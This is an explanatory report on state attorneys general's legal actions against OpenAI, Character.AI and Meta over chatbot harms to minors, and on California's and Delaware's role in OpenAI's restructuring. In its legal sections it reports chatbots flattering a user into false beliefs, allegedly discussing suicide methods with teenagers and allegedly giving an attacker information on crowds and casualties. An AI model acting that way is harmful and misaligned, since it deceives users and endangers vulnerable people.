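Florida's complaint is the best single guide to the legal theories, because it uses nearly all of them. It has ten counts. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act: unfair acts, unconscionable acts, deceptive acts, and violations of COPPA. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. (The list in PPC Land (2026) leaves out public nuisance and has an extra count of unfair acts, but Tom's Hardware includes nuisance, and Florida has asked the court for a finding on it.)

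To prove deception, the state has to show that a claim or omission by the company was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It generally does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, or produce a particular parent who believed the claim. PPC Land describes a LinkedIn advertisement in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" and additional parental controls. Florida says the parental controls work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts, and that the free version does not check anyone's age. If a 14-year-old can avoid the protections by claiming to be 20, "always-on" looks misleading. OpenAI could reply that the protections were always on for users it knew to be teenagers.

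Other safety claims are less specific. The eight states also cite OpenAI's nonprofit status and its pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, a pledge they say it never fulfilled. A judge may doubt that the pledge mattered to consumers, since many parents seem unlikely to choose a homework assistant because of it.

A practice can be unfair even if the company was honest about it. Federal regulators and many states consider a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Some Florida courts apply an older, looser test, under which conduct is unfair if it offends public policy or is unscrupulous. Unconscionable conduct, the subject of a separate count, usually means taking gross advantage of people who can't protect themselves.

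Sycophancy fits best here. Florida cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over a long series of conversations that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the logs and found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of exchanges and flattered him in 91%. A court that has to weigh injury against benefits needs to know both how bad the behaviour could get and how common it was, and one man's logs are evidence only of the first. Florida also cites a broader Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone cannot separate flattery from correct answers, because "yes" is sometimes correct, as when a user asks whether water boils at 100°C.

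A maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The plaintiff must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate, and that this caused the injury. Courts developed these rules for things like cars and power tools, so the first dispute is whether a chatbot counts as a product. Another, practical difficulty is that the company may have retired the model that gave the fatal answer before the trial. OpenAI can defend its warnings by pointing to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. Florida has to respond that a warning about wrong facts does not prepare a parent for a chatbot that discusses methods of suicide.

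To prove **negligence**, Florida must show that OpenAI owed people a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Gross negligence requires more, roughly a conscious disregard of an obvious danger. Florida's strongest allegations concern the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to get ahead of Google, cut months of planned safety evaluation to about one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee recalled that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

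AI safety practice matters most directly to this count, since a jury would have to decide how much testing is enough. No settled standard exists, and the parties would probably use expert witnesses to argue over what it should be. The December 2025 demand for safety tests before release could help the states show what counted as reasonable care, but only for models released after it.

**Fraudulent misrepresentation** resembles deception but is much harder to prove. The state must show that OpenAI made a statement it knew was false, that it wanted people to rely on it, and that someone did and was harmed as a result. Florida may have included the count mainly because its evidence about Altman's honesty bears on what he knew. Much of that evidence became public in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

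To win a **public nuisance** claim, a state must show that the company unreasonably endangered the public as a whole. The claim is attractive because of a remedy called abatement, in which a court can order the company to end the danger and pay to repair the damage, without counting individual victims. Courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of a lawful product. But in August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million abatement order against Meta. Because state law differs, the same nuisance claim against OpenAI could succeed in one of the October cases and fail in another.

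Florida also accuses OpenAI of violating COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. COPPA requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company has actual knowledge of the child's age. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. Actual knowledge can be hard to prove because a company that never asks for ages can claim it did not know them, but Florida alleges that OpenAI knew. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA itself only in federal court, so Florida treats the breach as a violation of its own consumer law. OpenAI used this count to argue that a federal judge should hear the case.

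Negligence and product liability claims also raise the question of whose injury the state is suing over. Florida seeks damages on behalf of its people, but families such as the Raines, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, have their own lawsuits. A court will want to avoid making OpenAI pay twice for one death. Consumer protection penalties avoid this problem because they are meant to punish the conduct, not compensate victims.

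### How the penalties add up

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation, as two invented examples show:

- **Hypothetical A:** the court counts misleading advertisements and finds 25. The maximum penalty is 25 × $10,000 = $250,000.
- **Hypothetical B:** the court counts accounts of children under 13 whose data OpenAI collected without consent, and finds 20,000. The maximum penalty is 20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million.

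The second sum is 800 times the first, though the conduct might be the same. Juries sometimes accept the larger kind of count. In New Mexico's case against Meta, jurors found 75,000 violations, and at the state's cap of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. The same count would come to $750 million under Florida's cap.

These are maximums, and a judge may award much less. The penalty applies only to the consumer protection counts. PPC Land reports that investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion, so even $200 million would be about 0.02% of the company's value. For a company of that size, a court order to verify ages or delay releases could easily cost more than the fine, and separate penalties from 12 states would matter more than a penalty from one state.

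### The defences, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important ruling on chatbots and user harm came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google. She sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking with a Character.AI chatbot that she alleged had encouraged him to do it. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 the judge let most of it continue.

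Two parts of her decision help the states. She held that Character.AI could be treated as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' rights to receive speech.

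A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Judge Conway therefore did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. She left the speech question open for later, but Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before she had decided it. No higher court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

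**Free speech** therefore remains an available defence. OpenAI is using it in private suits over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence has little force against the deception counts, because a company has no constitutional right to mislead consumers in its advertising. It has more force against some of the remedies, such as the ban on minors using ChatGPT that Texas and Florida want, which would block questions about algebra along with dangerous ones. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because minors have free speech rights of their own.

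**Section 230** of the federal Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over users' posts. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the answer, and the statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. A company could argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, or that a user's prompt produced the reply. Character Technologies has a somewhat better version of this argument than OpenAI because its users create many of the characters. But it did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case, so Judge Conway did not rule on it. The states have also framed their claims to avoid Section 230. A false statement in a company's own advertisement is the company's speech,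 no matter who writes the chatbot's answers.

Causation may be the most difficult defence for the states to overcome. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame an earlier party for a person's decision to kill himself or others unless the result was foreseeable. According to PPC Land, the widow's suit alleges that Ikner exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, and that it told him when the student union was busiest and how many casualties would attract national coverage. OpenAI can reply that he might have found the same facts elsewhere and carried out the attack anyway. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits by survivors and victims' families, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

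This defence is weaker against the states than against the families. A family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state suing for deception has to prove only that the company's claims were misleading, and it can seek penalties and a court order without proving that ChatGPT caused a death. Claims of negligence, product liability and nuisance offer larger remedies, but they require the state to prove causation too.

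### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A state also needs a defendant that can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky unsealed its allegations. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and blamed legal expenses along with the price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Employees had also been leaving. Legal pressure evidently contributed, but a company losing that much might have failed without any action by attorneys general. US bankruptcy law lets states keep enforcing their laws against a bankrupt company, though they generally have to wait with other creditors to collect money.

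The proceedings quickly gave the states leverage, because the company needed a judge's approval to sell itself. At the first hearing, on 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect young users and their data. (WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) counts 24 states, apparently for the same filing.) Their lawyer told the judge that the states were also negotiating a settlement over chatbots that impersonated medical professionals and subjected children to sexualised or abusive conversations. The states did not want the same problems to recur under a new owner.

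In their notice to the court, the attorneys general pointed out that the company held users' chats, their declared and inferred ages, and what they had disclosed about their emotions and health (The National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #512*, 2026). They set out nine conditions for a sale. In early November, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form the company had prepared for bidders.

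The court then ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who reviews the sale of personal data and recommends safeguards to the judge. Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) credits the states' request for this appointment. On 20 November the states formally objected to the sale. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users had declared themselves under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). They also complained that the purchase contract did not require the buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or users' requests to delete their data.

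The company announced the winning bids on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to the technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This met part of what the states wanted, and the seller appeared to lose little by it because it had already barred minors from open-ended chats. The buyer would receive adults' chats with the platform, and might also receive those of children who had lied about their age if the company had not identified them as minors. The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

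## Did chatbot makers change their products because of this pressure?

Between September 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta each restricted how teenagers could use their chatbots. Attorneys general had pressed all three companies by then, but so had bereaved parents, journalists, Congress and a federal agency, often within days of one another. The timing therefore rules out some explanations for the changes but rarely narrows them to one.

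| Date | Pressure | Company's move |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | Texas subpoenas Character Technologies and Meta | |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | |
| 26 August | The Raine family sues OpenAI | |
| 2 September | | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 5 September | California and Delaware write to OpenAI | |
| 11 September | Federal inquiry into companion chatbots | |
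| 16 September | Senate hearing on chatbot harms | OpenAI announces plans for age prediction |
| 29 September | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October | California enacts SB 243 | |
| 17 October | | Meta previews parental controls for AI characters |
| 29 October | | Character.AI announces its limits for under-18s |
| 9 December | 42 attorneys general send 16 demands, due 16 January | |
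| 20 January 2026 | | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction |
| 23 January | | Meta announces a pause on AI characters for teenagers |

### The federal inquiry and California's new law

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that children and teenagers use as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they evaluated the safety of their chatbots, limited children's use and warned parents. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the orders also covered user engagement and internal governance, and the FTC often takes years to turn such answers into a public report. Because the inquiry was a study, companies that answered truthfully faced no immediate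 penalty from it.

Meanwhile, California's Assembly passed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in the week the FTC announced its inquiry, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

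SB 243 does not require companies to stop minors from chatting, so it cannot fully explain why Character.AI did. But by letting people sue, the law made every young user a somewhat larger legal risk.

The Senate hearing added publicity. A mother from East Texas testified about her son and Character.AI, and told the senators that she was the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company (Doe, 2025).

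### OpenAI's parental controls

OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) and The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) present the controls as following that lawsuit. The letter from California and Delaware cannot have prompted the promise, because it came three days later. The 44 attorneys general wrote a week before the promise but did not ask for parental controls.

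The controls work only if a parent or teenager invites the other to link accounts and the other accepts. The teenager's account then gets less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice, memory or image generation. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents when they see acute distress.

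OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the controls are meant to help families guide how ChatGPT works at home. It also names the attorneys general of California and Delaware among the policymakers who helped inform the company's approach. None of the three companies credited attorneys general more directly. OpenAI had a motive to be generous with credit, though, because the same two officials were then reviewing its restructuring. That review also gave them more influence than most other attorneys general had, and they may well have shaped details of the controls, though it was the lawsuit that prompted OpenAI to develop them. OpenAI did not identify any feature the two officials had asked for.

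Age prediction is meant to reach teenagers whose parents never link an account. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies the teenage settings even when the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI began the rollout four days after the deadline in the coalition's December letter, which asked companies to match conversations to a user's age. But it had announced the plan almost three months before the letter, so the coalition could have affected when the rollout began, though not the decision to do it.

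OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it introduced teen accounts that ban romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, according to Boston 25 News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*. State pressure is a more plausible cause here than in September 2025, because OpenAI now faced a lawsuit from Florida and the coalition's subpoena, served by New York, as well as letters. But it also faced many private lawsuits. Eight states still sued two months after the teen accounts were introduced.

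### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

Character Technologies made the most drastic change, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also promised a new age-verification system and a separate service where teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The app would lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the change, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

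The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, which concerned both the content teenagers might see and the effects of open-ended chat "even when content controls work perfectly". Better filters would not address the second concern, that long conversations with an artificial companion may themselves be a problem.

Futurism points out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits against the company. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter, because a defendant has good reason not to connect a safety change with a pending case. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in an interview that the company would eventually have made the change anyway, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). Even if he was right, outside pressure may have made the company act sooner.

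Attorneys general were probably among the regulators asking questions. Texas had been investigating the company for ten months and had served a subpoena in August. By January 2026 the company said it had been in talks with Kentucky's attorney general for months, so those talks may have begun before the announcement. But the FTC was also asking questions, and the company did not name any regulator.

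Other pressures were at least as visible. More families had sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta in Colorado. Earlier in October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill on chatbots the day before the company acted. One day is too short to plan a change of this size, so the announcement can at most have affected the timing.

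Character.AI's earlier behaviour also suggests that private lawsuits mattered. In October 2024 it introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Texas did not announce its investigation until December. Several other states also began investigating only after a wrongful-death suit, according to The National Law Review.

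### Meta's pause on AI characters

Meta first offered parents more control. In October 2025 it previewed settings that would let them turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics came up, but not the full conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant.

Three months later, before those settings had arrived, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. The pause covers users who gave a teenager's birthday and users who say they are adults but whom Meta's software flags as probably younger, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). Teenagers could still use Meta's assistant, the main subject of the attorneys general's May 2025 letter.

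Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026) reports that Meta said it was building a new version of the characters with parental controls. This does not fully explain the pause, because Meta had been preparing the controls since October while leaving the old characters available, and it could have continued to do so.

Meta's decision to halt teen access to its AI characters may have other explanations. The deadline in the December letter had passed a week earlier. Meta also faced two trials over harm to children from its apps, one due to start in Los Angeles the following week and one brought by New Mexico's attorney general. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, places the announcement just days before the New Mexico trial. A company about to face a jury would rather not have the products in question still running. Because the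 trials were so close together, the date alone is not enough to separate the state's influence from that of the private plaintiffs in Los Angeles. The Reuters investigation into Meta's chatbot rules explains why the characters were controversial, but it was five months old by then, so it does little to explain a sudden decision in late January.

### A task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

Some attorneys general also tried working with AI companies. On 13 November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The Attorney General Alliance helps run it. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) mentions other industry leaders but names no other company or attorney general as a member.

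The task force set out to identify emerging problems with AI, develop basic safeguards for developers to follow, and give attorneys general a permanent forum to coordinate their responses. Children were a priority. Jackson said that Congress had not put basic protections in place and that the states could not wait. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said attorneys general had "a key role" in making sure the technology earned people's trust.

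This approach lets engineers explain which safeguards are feasible before a state writes them into a settlement, and lets attorneys general learn about new products without issuing a subpoena. It also lets companies help write the standards that the same officials may later use to judge them. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publicly commit to adopting whatever the task force recommended.

The task force does not appear to have published any safeguards by December 2026. Less than a month after its launch, the 42 attorneys general issued a letter with their own list of 16 safeguards. Brown signed it, but Jackson did not. The coalition still investigated OpenAI in 2026, despite the partnership. None of the product changes can be traced to the task force, and OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's limits predate it.

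### Do the safeguards work?

The best independent numbers come from the Common Sense Media test that Oregon cites against OpenAI. In that test, ChatGPT's version for teenagers offered no help in a quarter of cases. The testers chose the prompts, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The result also can't show whether OpenAI's changes made ChatGPT safer, because that would require running the same prompts on the earlier version. Common Sense Media had worked with OpenAI on the parental controls, so it is not simply a hostile critic.

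OpenAI concedes that people can get around its guardrails. A teenager can also decline to link accounts, or unlink later, although the parent is then notified. Age prediction should help with both problems, but its value depends on how many teenagers it treats as adults and how many adults it treats as teenagers. Treating more doubtful cases as minors would reduce the first error but probably increase the second.

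Character.AI's limits on minors have a similar weakness. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks the day after the announcement. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. It also describes Stories, a feature still open to minors, in which users set up scenes between chatbots, some of them romantic or violent. Kentucky was suing the company and gave no success rate for the false birthdates, so its claim still needs independent testing. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells parents that under-18s have had no open-ended chats since 25 November 2025, but it is describing the company's rule and reports no test of it.

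Nobody appears to have published comparable numbers from a test of Character.AI's or Meta's age checks. In a useful test, testers would open accounts with false adult birthdays, write as 14-year-olds would, and count how many accounts the software catches and how long it takes. Some attorneys general could pay for such a test, and they would learn more from the result than from a company's promise to comply.

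### Did the attorneys general lead or follow?

New Mexico provides the best evidence that an attorney general can make a company change its chatbot. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the state had won a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Meta cannot drop this ban when public attention moves on, as it could drop a voluntary pause.

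Attorneys general also seem to have influenced companies without a court order. Character Technologies cited regulators, and OpenAI credited two attorneys general by name. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reported that some companies had begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations. Attorneys general could seek penalties under laws already in force, while the FTC was still conducting a study and Congress was still holding hearings.

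Some evidence suggests that the attorneys general were reacting to events. Their August letter responded to a Reuters investigation that had already prompted Meta to change its chatbot rules. Their December letter relied mostly on deaths that families and journalists had made public. OpenAI promised parental controls before the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it, and Character Technologies had already changed its product in response to a mother's lawsuit, or at least on the day it was filed.

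Comparing the companies also suggests that the letters alone were not enough. Both industry letters went to companies such as Anthropic, Apple and Microsoft as well, but the three that made these changes were the ones under the heaviest pressure from lawsuits and the press. If the letters had been enough, companies under little other pressure should have made similar changes. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the others may have had few teenage users or stricter rules to begin with.

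The evidence suggests that attorneys general mostly followed others in 2025. Parents and reporters found the problems and prompted the first changes, and the attorneys general made it riskier for companies to stop there. The case that they influenced companies is weakest for the launch of OpenAI's parental controls, plausible for Character.AI's limits, and strongest for Meta's pause, when a state trial was days away.

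Even after a trial, attorneys general did not always prioritize chatbots. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that it had designed its social media platforms to be addictive to children. Meta (2026) lists terms that include daily time limits, a block on overnight use and annual checks by an independent auditor for five years, but no restriction on AI characters. Torrez, who was not part of the deal, said he had hoped it would include New Mexico's chatbot ban. The settlement also requires Meta to get better at detecting teenagers who claim to be adults, which could make the company's limits on AI characters harder to evade.

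## How did California and Delaware gain a say in OpenAI's restructuring?

California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because the company began as a charity and a charity still controlled it. Neither state's attorney general could veto the deal, but either could have challenged it in court, and OpenAI had promised its investors a new structure within two years. After a year of talks, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of the business, and both attorneys general agreed not to object.

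### A charity with a business under it

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and barred private people from profiting from it, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

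OpenAI (2024) reports that donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before profit and that the business might never make money.

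The board tested its control in November 2023 by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees backed him, and he got his job back. Public Citizen, a consumer group, concluded in a later letter to both attorneys general that the nonprofit was "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. It urged them to dissolve the nonprofit and put its assets to charitable use elsewhere. OpenAI maintained that the episode had strengthened the nonprofit, because five new independent directors joined the board in the following months.

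In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control" the company's operations. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors wanted conventional shares before they would provide as much money as it needed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that the plan would let OpenAI become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

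By accepting the first plan, the attorneys general would also have given up most of their authority over OpenAI. They supervise charities, and the charity would have become a minority shareholder in the business. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. If they neglect the mission, only shareholders can take them to court, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out.

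### What each state could have asked a court to do

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. Under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Almost nobody in a group that large can show a personal stake strong enough to sue, so in practice protecting their interests depends on the attorney general.

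California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state law that makes his office the main supervisor of charitable assets in California. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and joined the state's register of charities in 2017. The same law allowed Bonta to demand documents and sworn testimony.

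Under the charitable trust doctrine, California courts treat money that a charity accepts for a declared purpose, and what the charity builds with it, as held in trust for that purpose. If OpenAI's nonprofit had handed its research to private owners for less than it was worth, Bonta could have argued that the nonprofit was giving away trust property.

The two states' powers overlap, and OpenAI might have tried to set one against the other. Courts usually leave a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings, to the state where it is incorporated. The petitioners in California argued that this rule did not stop Bonta from protecting assets that OpenAI had built in his state. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) declined to argue the point, telling Bonta that it was not worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both offices.

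The petitioners wanted Bonta to ask a court to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and order the transfer of those assets to an independent nonprofit. Their model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion.

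Bonta might have struggled to get the transfer. OpenAI replied that the charity's main asset was its stake in the subsidiary, which the charity had never diverted to anyone, and that the health care cases rested on a statute that applies only to health facilities. A temporary halt would have been a more modest request. Jennings could have asked for something similar in Delaware by suing the directors for breaching their duty to the mission.

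If the attorneys general of California and Delaware had objected to OpenAI's plan, they would have had to persuade a judge. In the end they promised not to object. Fortune overstated their power when it wrote that the plan required approval from both.

Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have seriously damaged the company by delaying its restructuring. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported that month that the company had promised investors it would convert within two years or let them have their money back. In May 2025, OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". In making this argument for the restructuring, OpenAI also told Bonta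 how much a delay would hurt it.

Courts are slow by comparison. Musk filed his federal suit against OpenAI in August 2024, and evidence from it was still coming out in May 2026, 21 months later. A state lawsuit that began in spring 2025 and took as long would have lasted into 2027, after the two years had ended.

### The first inquiries

Delaware acted first. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert, and wrote that her office should be able to examine the terms before the deal closed. Axios noted that Delaware has a reputation for leaving companies and nonprofits largely alone. Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that the state rarely intervenes at this level, and that when it does, the case usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit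 hospitals.

On 6 December 2024 one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what the new structure would be, and what the assets were worth. He wanted answers by 8 January 2025. Despite the two inquiries, the first plan OpenAI announced, three weeks after the letter, did not yet leave the nonprofit in charge.

At the end of December, Jennings also told the federal court hearing Musk's case that she was investigating, in an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a lawsuit give the judge information or arguments. Musk's side welcomed the investigation but complained that it came late and could not protect Musk's interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

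### The campaign outside

The groups that pressed the two offices had different aims. Public Citizen had been writing to them since the failed dismissal of Altman. Meta, a direct competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion. It argued that startups would copy OpenAI and enjoy the tax advantages of a charity until they were ready to make money.

On 9 April 2025, a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to sue. They were mainly concerned about the charity's assets. They thought OpenAI's board had already failed to protect these, so they wanted the assets transferred to another organisation.

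Later that month Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, published a letter to both attorneys general that was more concerned with who would control AGI. *An Open Letter* pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important, and asked why the company was treating them as obstacles a year later. The coalition wanted the nonprofit to keep control, which is much closer to what happened than Public Citizen's proposal to dissolve it.

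A group of former employees also tried to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, but the judge did not accept it. In its May letter to Bonta, OpenAI quoted the brief's praise for the 2019 structure as evidence that the structure had protected the mission, although the former employees had praised it to argue against changing it.

Musk was the most powerful critic of the restructuring, but he was an awkward ally for the others because he owned a competitor, xAI. He had first sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the bid at once, but it gave critics a figure to cite if OpenAI tried to put a low value on the nonprofit's share.

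Musk also named Bonta as a defendant, and Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Musk applied for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused in April because it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers promptly told the federal judge about the refusal in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

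OpenAI suspected that Musk and other competitors were behind much of the criticism. It told Bonta that its most powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it failed, had "sponsored a false narrative". Later in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several critics, including the advocacy group Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin was active in Not For Private Gain. Calvin wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

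OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied publicly that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief in the case, but Encode's messages with legislators seem a poor way to find out who funds it.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would get ordinary shares. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the nonprofit's control was the one key difference from the first plan.

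| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The corporation's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints the corporation's directors |
| What its leaders must put first | The mission | Nothing: they balance the mission against other interests | Nothing: they balance the mission against other interests |
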